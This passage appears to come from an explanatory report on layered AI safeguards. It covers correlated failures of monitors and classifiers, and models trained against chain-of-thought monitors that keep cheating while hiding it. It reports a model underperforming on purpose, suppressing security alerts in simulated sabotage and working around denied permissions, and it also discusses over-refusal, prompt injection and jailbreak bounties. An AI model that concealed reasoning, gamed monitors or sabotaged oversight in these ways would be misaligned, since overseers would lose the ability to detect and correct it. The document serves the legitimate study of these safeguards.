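- Capability: models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people who use some of them to check the others.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
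- Evaluation: judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
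| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses. Five conditions could defeat RLHF, and the same five could defeat RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization. By this table, a developer who adds both of them to RLHF covers none of RLHF's weaknesses. Dung and Mai explain that the weaknesses overlap because all three techniques share a training process and rely on the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it.

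Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, since generalization is the only weakness they share in the table. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether the two are compatible. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory but would be expensive, so a company racing its competitors is unlikely to choose them.

Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgments highly exploratory, and their paper is inconsistent about some of them. For example, they warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark both as no problem in their table. A "yes" in the table is also not a probability, so it cannot be used as a value for β or ρ. Techniques that train the same model are not separate layers in the fault tree's sense, because they produce one set of weights that either behaves well or does not.

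Dung and Mai's analysis leaves out monitoring, containment and other security measures, so it supports only the conclusion that stacking several kinds of feedback training adds less protection than one would expect from the number of techniques. They regard the omitted measures as promising additions because those measures work so differently from feedback training.

### Experiments on shared errors

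The classic evidence that separately built systems fail together comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption.

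Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs had each passed 200 acceptance tests, the experimenters ran them all on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

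Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases, but this happened on 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the experimenters examined appeared at both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

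The experiment used one small program, and most of the people who wrote versions of it had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them made some of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Changing the agent system often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems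 in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs contained the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, so the remaining failures came mainly from common causes, as in the beta-factor model.

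*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. Solutions from different models failed together less often than solutions from the same model, but still far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Language models also share errors outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies and architectures. A Google model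 and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

This figure is not the ρ in the formula for two layers. It describes what happens once both models are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often they are wrong on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that comes closer to ρ by correcting for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions without having anything in common. The measure is

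κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models, κ rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

Both 2025 studies used models that developers have since replaced, and tested them on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a safeguard's task. But the 2026 coding experiments used much newer models and also suggest that more capable models share more errors. If so, two strong models from different companies may be less effective at catching each other's misses than two weaker ones would be, at least relative to their individual miss rates.

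### A monitor built from the model it watches

A copy of a developer's best model is a convenient monitor for that model because it is the most capable reviewer available, but it is likely to share the model's blind spots. Ghanem explains that a model tends not to flag the kinds of flaws it tends to write, because it does not recognize them as flaws. His wider claim is that AI systems with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, but he presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

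Studies of models that grade other models provide closer evidence. Kim and colleagues found that a judge working from its own answers inflates the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues found that judges favored models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after the researchers corrected for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

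These mistakes are unintentional. Deliberate misconduct could be worse, because misalignment could itself cause several safeguards to fail together. The warning by Shah and colleagues about monitors that deliberately stay silent applies most strongly when the monitor is a copy of the model it checks, because the copy has whatever unintended goal training gave the original.

A monitor's ordinary miss rate is therefore the wrong value for m. A monitor may miss 10% of the flaws that testers plant but 40% of those that a copy of itself produces. The developer needs the second figure, and to get it must test the monitor on failures of the model it will watch. A copy of the model can still be a useful monitor, since it will catch many slips that the model makes in one run but not in another. But it should not be the only monitor, and its approval is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

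### The case against more layers

Even a layer that catches something has drawbacks, such as blocking harmless requests. In the illustrative model by Darapaneni and colleagues, an input classifier and an output classifier together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. Wrongful blocks accumulate as layers are added, while the benefit levels off. Suppose each layer in the beta-factor example also blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others. Going from three layers to ten then reduces the combined miss rate only from 0.011 to 0.010 but raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 6% to 18%.

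OscarD gives several other objections. Adding components makes a system harder to understand, so its designers are more likely to make a mistake when they argue that it is safe. The components can interfere with each other. They can also give attackers more places to start, such as a monitor with permission to read every file. A small team that divides its effort among many layers may finish none of them properly. Researchers might also build minor defenses because they find the main problem, aligning a highly capable system, so discouraging.

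More layers can create false confidence. Knight and Leveson describe how some advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it accepts a mediocre classifier because a monitor is behind it.

A commenter on OscarD's post replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail in a way nobody foresaw, not as an excuse for weak barriers. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so a developer must choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both are right, and the choice depends mostly on how correlated the layers' failures are.

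Weak layers are worth adding when they fail for different reasons. Suppose again that the first layer misses 10% of attempts. Adding a second layer with a miss rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3 gives a combined miss rate of about 0.025. An independent second layer that misses 20% gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, which is slightly better, even though that layer misses four times as many attempts on its own. OscarD accepts that uncorrelated layers can be very useful even when each has only a small chance of stopping an attack. They may also delay the attacker or raise an alarm.

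On balance, the objections are much stronger against adding a fourth or fifth safeguard of the same kind than against adding a second of a different kind. The number of safeguards is therefore a poor measure of protection, and a developer that reports it should also report what the safeguards have in common.

### Making layers differ

Getting the second layer from another company makes the safeguards more diverse, but less than one might expect. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, surrounding tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing the vendor usually changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but the training data may still overlap heavily because every developer draws on much the same public text.

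Changing the method of checking makes a bigger difference. A rule that blocks all network connections doesn't depend on judging whether a connection looks suspicious, so an argument that persuades a language model has no effect on it. File permissions, conventional programs that scan code for known flaws, and mathematical proofs have the same advantage. But each covers only certain kinds of failure, and none can detect a plausible lie in a progress report.

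Layers can also use different information. A classifier that reads one message at a time and a monitor that looks at an account's activity over a month have different blind spots, even if both are language models. In the hidden-instructions example, Darapaneni and colleagues get the largest improvement by splitting the work between two models. One reads untrusted documents but has no permissions, and the other has permissions but sees only a structured summary. In their illustration, this separation reduces the share of successful attacks from 42% to about 4%, although an attack carried through the summary would defeat it.

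Layers can fail together because they check against the same flawed standard, and this cause is easy to overlook. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures in their experiment to an ambiguity in the specification. In an AI company, the specification may be a written policy on dangerous requests. If developers use the same policy to train the model's refusals and to label examples for the classifier, both layers will permit whatever the policy omits. To find these gaps, a specialist in the harm who has not worked on the policy could write test requests based on the ways people might cause that harm.

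Names are an unreliable guide to whether two safeguards differ. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and its developers proposed it as a complement to other safeguards. Yet Goel and colleagues cite research that found it functionally similar to training a model to refuse.

Knight and Leveson recommended looking for common causes systematically, as hardware designers do, rather than hoping that separate development will produce diversity. For the coding agent, this could mean asking, for each pair of safeguards, what single event would disable both. For instance, if the same administrator account controls the sandbox and the monitor's alerts, one stolen password defeats both. Giving the monitor its own account would remove that common cause and would probably cost much less than adding a second monitor.

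## Alignment training and its effect on monitoring

Alignment training usually makes monitoring easier, because a well-aligned model misbehaves less. But if the developer rewards a model for passing the monitor, the model may learn to avoid detection and keep misbehaving. The monitor then misses more misbehavior and raises fewer alerts, so the training appears to have worked.

### Fewer attempts to catch

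Suppose a developer runs a model for N sessions. In a fraction a of them the model attempts something harmful, and the monitor misses a share m of those attempts. The expected number of missed events is:

missed events = N·a·m

The attempt rate a is the same kind of quantity as p in the formula for expected harm per task. Alignment training lowers a, and as long as m stays the same, halving a reduces expected harm as much as halving the miss rate. Alignment training can also prevent harms that nobody thought to monitor for.

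Alignment training can greatly reduce the number of misaligned actions a monitor has to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces. Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time, and Astra 3.4%. When they ran into a restriction such as a denied permission, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI made these situations difficult on purpose, so the rates are far above those in ordinary use. Still, they suggest that a monitor would have a fifth to a third as many attempts to catch with Astra as with Sol.

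When training makes harmful attempts rarer, a monitor becomes harder to run. Suppose a monitor detects 90 harmful attempts in a million sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. About one alert in 12 is genuine. If training cuts the attempts to a tenth, only about one alert in 110 is genuine, and the staff who investigate alerts may become careless. The monitor also becomes harder to evaluate. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) warns that as models misbehave less in tests, researchers have fewer cases from which to learn whether a monitor works.

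### When the monitor's verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests on a programming task and loses c points if a monitor flags it for cheating. Honest work passes with probability q, so it earns q points on average. Cheating always passes, and earns on average:

1 − c·(1 − m)

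With q = 0.3 and c = 2, cheating earns less than honest work as long as the monitor misses fewer than 65% of cheats. So at a miss rate of 10%, training discourages cheating in general. But the miss rate is an average over many kinds of cheating. A kind that the monitor never detects earns the full point every time, so training reinforces it. Raising the penalty does not discourage this kind, because the model never receives the penalty for it.

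In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts in a million sessions, and the monitor misses 10 of them. After the model is trained on the monitor's verdicts, it makes only 20 attempts in the same number of sessions, but the monitor misses 12.

| Events in a million sessions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 20 |
| Detected | 90 | 8 |
| Missed | 10 | 12 |

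After training, the model attempts harm a fifth as often, but the number of harmful events that the monitor misses rises from 10 to 12. It rises because training also encouraged the kind of attempt that the monitor overlooks. If training had removed only the attempts that the monitor could recognize, the number would have stayed at 10. It would have fallen if the model had learned a general lesson against cheating and applied it to the overlooked attempts too.

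Writing a′ and m′ for the rates after training, the training reduces missed events only if a′·m′ is less than a·m, or equivalently:

a′ / a < m / m′

In the example the miss rate rose sixfold, so the attempt rate had to fall more than sixfold to compensate. It fell fivefold.

The developer's dashboard does not show this, because it counts only detected events, N·a·(1 − m), which fall by 91%, from 90 to 8. A developer who assumes that the monitor still misses a tenth of attempts would estimate from the 8 alerts that there were about 9 attempts and one got through. In fact, there were 20 attempts and 12 got through. To discover the error, the developer needs evidence about m′ from another source, such as harmful actions that testers stage or a second monitor that was not used in the training.

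### Experiments on models trained against monitors

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI brought this problem to wide attention in March 2025 with *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied what happens when developers penalize a model for bad reasoning text. According to the summary in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), training directly against a chain-of-thought monitor can leave the bad behavior in place while making it harder to see in the reasoning.

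Anwar and colleagues produced an extreme case to try to repair it. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write short Python programs that passed a set of visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its chain of thought. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked. They then picked a saved version of the model that often cheated and concealed it. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. In the notation above, a is 0.863 and m is 0.986, so about 851 problems in every thousand ended in a missed cheat. Because the researchers selected this version for its concealment, the result shows that such training can go this badly but doesn't indicate how often it does.

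For the repair, they gave the model a further round of training without a monitor. The new reward measured how much a chain of thought z told a reader about the output o that followed it, given the prompt x:

reward = (1 / length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log of the average of P(o | x, z′)]

The average runs over the chains of thought z′ from several attempts at the same problem. The reward is high when an output is much more probable after its own chain of thought than after the others, and zero when the reasoning makes no difference. The model has no particular monitor to evade, because no monitor contributes to the reward. A second training term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, to discourage it from giving its words private meanings.

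After this training, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, so missed cheats fell from about 851 to about 167 per thousand problems. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Leaving out the penalty raised detection to 54.5%, but the monitor then wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs that did not cheat, compared with 3.9% with the penalty. The training helped, but even with the penalty the monitor missed more than three-fifths of the remaining cheats, which suggests that it is much better not to cause the damage in the first place.

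Monitorability can also fall when nobody trains against a monitor. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues reproduced work by Haskins and others, who trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on invented documents. The model learned from them to conceal product defects from customers, and they described a monitor that would look for such intentions. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the chain of thought. Even so, the trained model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, up from 0.7%, and the monitor recognized only 39.5% of the denials as deceptive. The repair reduced denials to 24.5% and raised detection to 93.1%.

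Training a model to reason more briefly, to save money, can have a similar but milder effect. When the researchers rewarded the same open model for shorter reasoning, its monitorability on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The score combines legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) introduced these measures as inexpensive stand-ins for monitorability. The repair recovered 56% of the average loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

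Some monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its words. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the model as it works. The argument about rewards applies to probes too, because training shapes a model's internal activity as well as its text, even though the model does not write that activity the way it writes text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training against tools for interpreting a model's internals removes much of their value for monitoring, just as it does for the chain of thought.

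There is less direct evidence on probes, and most of it comes from conditions milder than training a model to evade them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests how well deception probes work when a model answers in an unusual style, such as that of a pirate or a Shakespearean character. A probe could pass this test and still fail against a model that had been rewarded for evading it. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the reward for informative reasoning also improved a probe that predicted whether a model would respond safely to harmful requests. On one set of requests, the probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. So training can make a probe more accurate when the probe is not part of the reward.

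### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

The usual precaution is to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. The automated grader, often another language model, receives only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think anything without punishment, so it has no incentive to censor itself there.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, explains why the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning is worth protecting. It gives two reasons why that reasoning may reveal the model's intentions. The first is that models sometimes have to reason in text (necessity). Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers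 for each word. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. The second is that models tend to think out loud even when the task doesn't require it (propensity).

Training can erode a model's tendency to reason in its chain of thought more easily than its need to do so for difficult tasks. Harms that take careful planning should therefore remain visible to monitors for longer than simple ones, although the model could still write down harmless-looking parts of its reasoning and leave out the rest. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safeguards. They also ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

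Keeping the chain of thought hidden from graders has proved difficult. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6. OpenAI later found that some of its graders had also seen chains of thought, in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

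OpenAI investigated and concluded that accidentally exposing models' reasoning to graders during RL probably did little harm. This access had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the news would otherwise have caused.

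The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. This would affect about 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in average scores. But a modern training run may include so many attempts that the model learns to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research considers it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed evidence of this kind. It also thinks such a model would probably still reveal harmful actions in its reasoning as it carried them out. The monitor would keep most of its value for stopping harmful actions, but the developer would lose a warning that the model was misaligned.

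Checks for accidental exposure take fairly little effort. Redwood suggests that staff replace the chain of thought in a sample of training attempts, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. They can also inspect what the grader receives. If 8% of attempts are exposed, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one exposed attempt. If 0.01% are exposed, the chance is about 1%, so rare errors call for an automated scan of the whole run. OpenAI has built a system that looks for these errors.

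Hiding a model's reasoning from graders does not remove all training pressure on that reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to write innocent-looking answers can also make its reasoning look more innocent. New models may also inherit uninformative reasoning when developers train them on the outputs of older ones. Redwood considers both effects plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns companies and activists against focusing too much on it.

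This is a reason to keep at least one monitor out of training. Its verdicts should not affect rewards, the choice of training examples or, ideally, the choice of which version of the model to keep. Such a monitor can also help estimate how much another monitor misses. In the example with 20 attempts after training, suppose the held-out monitor finds 10 of them, and the training monitor caught 4 of those 10. This suggests that the training monitor misses about 60% of attempts. The estimate will be too low if the two monitors tend to miss the same attempts, so they should work as differently as possible.

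### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

For a while, the evidence suggested that blind graders were enough. In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability covering 24 test environments. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and reading the chain of thought was far more effective than reading only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability across two large training runs. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models could not easily shape their reasoning when instructed to, and presented this as reassuring.

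Astra reversed both findings within months. OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by giving it a question with an instruction about that reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, and checking whether it complies. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of thought of similar length. At roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can't follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning is unlikely to be able to hide a plan, though following one doesn't show that it can.

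OpenAI measures monitorability by asking a second model, the monitor, what Astra did and comparing the answer with the facts. The score is essentially the share of positive cases the monitor recognizes multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that is right about 90% of each would score 0.81, and one that flags everything would score zero.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that read everything both did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitors needed. Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra, but part of this gain did not come from better behavior. In one test, Astra still tried to hide a violation but scored higher because it was less skilled than Sol at hiding it.

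OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitoring when instructed to. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed by monitors designed to detect this. In simulated sabotage, it sometimes kept the production monitoring system from assigning the priority that pages the security team. A specialized monitor with access to the full record caught almost everything. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required, so the risk may be limited mainly to harm that takes little reasoning.

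However, that limit is moving. Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times longer. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and that this increase was correlated with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place. If this is right, Astra became harder to monitor even though OpenAI largely followed the rule about blind graders, so the rule is not enough to keep a model monitorable.

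Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design also alarmed several safety experts because it uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more work between written words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in control.

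OpenAI released Astra because its results on alignment tests had improved, and it calls alignment the primary means of preventing misaligned behavior. In the formula's terms, the company was betting that *a* had fallen by more than *m* had risen. This is hard to check, as one of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence shows. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Sol and Astra and counted actions that a user would strongly object to. The count was 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra.

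But OpenAI identified these actions by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's are less informative. If the share of bad actions that the judge recognized also fell by slightly more than half, Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. A drop that large seems unlikely, because Astra also did better in tests that measured its actions directly. Even so, the flags probably overstate the improvement, and Astra's ability to recognize some tests adds to the uncertainty.

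OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It is studying whether it can reverse the increase in control, and whether monitors of internal activity could take over some of the monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, is more pessimistic and puts the chances "very high" that chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer do its present job within a year. One sharp decline is weak evidence for such a confident forecast, but it is enough to rule out a safety plan that needs monitorability to stay at its 2025 level.

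Developers can also accept more computation or slightly lower capability to make a model easier to monitor, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A developer might accept this tradeoff for an agent with access to sensitive systems but not for a tool that summarizes emails.

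### Whether to train away a known fault

Some people question whether developers should keep a useful monitoring signal out of training. Suppose a monitor detects that a model cheats on its work. The cheating harms users now, and the monitor may be the only practical way to detect it, especially on tasks whose results are hard to check. A critic could argue that it is perverse to keep recording the cheating without using the record to correct it.

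Korbak and colleagues accept a mild form of this argument. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could substantially improve alignment, and they warn that an unconditional commitment to preserve today's monitorability might rule this out. They think a developer might reasonably choose such supervision if it improved alignment dramatically and reduced monitorability only a little.

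The main reply, from Redwood Research, is that developers need these measurements to decide whether a model is safe and when to stop. Training on a measurement makes it a worse guide to everything else. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* applies the point to faults a model has already learned. Penalizing only the cases a monitor detects risks teaching the model to evade the monitor, so the commenter thinks it safest to fix the flawed training tasks and restart the run.

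The disagreement is largely about how models generalize from being penalized for detected cheating. A model may learn not to cheat, in which case the signal was worth using, or it may learn which cheating goes undetected, in which case the developer has neither corrected the cheating nor kept a monitor that can detect it. Current evidence does not establish which outcome is more common in the largest models, and a developer who has trained on every signal can no longer find out. This favors keeping some signals out of training, at least for harms that are hard to see in a model's actions. The case for using every signal in training is stronger for faults such as rudeness, which anyone can see in the answers and a developer can correct without consulting the chain of thought.

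A third option is often to base the reward on something other than the monitor, or to repair the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward, and keep the monitor for measurement. In the programming experiment, for example, hidden tests identified the cheating without referring to the reasoning, so a developer could base the reward on tests like these. This still creates some pressure, though much less than a penalty applied in every session. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and repair exploitable tasks over many training runs, the resulting models may gradually shift toward faults that the monitor does not reveal.

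### Resistance to attack and ordinary performance

Alignment training can also conflict with usefulness when developers harden a model against hostile inputs. Researchers first studied this in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Training classifiers on these altered pictures, known as adversarial training, made them more resistant but usually less accurate on unaltered ones.

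Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of animals from their outlines alone and 96% if it also uses faint textures in the fur. An attacker can change the textures without anyone noticing, but not the outlines. A classifier that resists this attack has to ignore the textures, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs falls to 90%.

Alignment training can make a language model too cautious. A model may refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in documents may ignore one that its user wanted it to follow.

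Recent results suggest that safety training need not make a model much less useful. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, partly to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In OpenAI's own tests, 96.23% of these attacks failed against Sol and 99.79% failed against Astra. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its own collection. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than Sol and scored higher on a test of medical questions from professionals, with 64.7 compared to Sol's 60.5.

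The two models in these figures differ in much more than hardening. Astra is more capable overall, which could hide a loss of usefulness caused by hardening. To measure any such loss, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without hardening and compare the two versions on ordinary work. The results show that a developer can improve both resistance and usefulness from one model to the next, but they do not rule out that hardening itself reduced usefulness.

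A developer can also limit which users face extra refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk, while keeping the ordinary refusal boundary for everyone else. Most people therefore avoid the extra refusals, but a biology teacher flagged by mistake would still get them.

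## Refusals, filters and tiered access against misuse

A developer that wants to refuse more requests from suspicious users, or fewer from trusted ones, needs evidence about who its users are and what they are trying to do. It can collect this evidence at several points, from when someone opens an account to when staff close it.

### The path of a dangerous request

A developer's first chance to act against someone who wants a chat service's help with growing a dangerous pathogen is when that person signs up. The developer can check who the person is, for instance through a payment card, an identity document or confirmation from an employer. No other step can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who writes exactly like one, but the developer can't learn from this check what the person will ask.

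An input classifier checks the request first. It can block an openly dangerous question before the service uses any compute to answer it, but it can assess only the user's side of the exchange.

The next safeguard is the main model's trained refusal. The model usually has more subject knowledge than a small classifier, so it may detect that a harmless-looking question completes a dangerous plan. The weakness of this safeguard is that the attacker talks to the model directly, and an argument that persuades the model also removes the refusal.

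If the model complies, an output classifier checks the answer. It can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, whatever reasons the user gave for asking. Most chat services display an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to score the text continuously and stop the answer partway if necessary.

All of this takes seconds and concerns one conversation. Later review can cover weeks of activity across several accounts, which may reveal a pattern in requests that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in June 2026 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. After a review, the provider can warn the user, tighten the account's limits or close it. Only this step makes the next attempt harder, and its effect lasts until the person opens another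 account.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, GovAI, August 2026) identifies five practices on three levels. At the model level, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and shape the model's behavior in later training, which produces refusals. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they evaluate a model before release, and the results influence who gets access and which safeguards the model needs. Later safeguards depend on these evaluations, because a developer that underestimates what a model can do will not build a filter for that capability.

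### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published test results for two generations of input and output filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, which starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what users may and may not ask for. Users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but not for help acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes sample questions and answers for each category, and the researchers translate and reword these to produce more. They then train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and retrain.

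Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions in a field. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report initially appeared to meet this standard, but Anthropic found that a fault in the surrounding software had let some text through after the output classifier flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too restrictive to use as a product.

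The researchers measured the contribution of each layer on a sample of the testers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. So the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier missed a quarter of those that got past both. Designers need these conditional miss rates because they already include any tendency of the layers to fail together. The small effect of refusal training is less informative, because the testers had apparently diluted many of their questions to get past the classifiers, which left the model with less to refuse.

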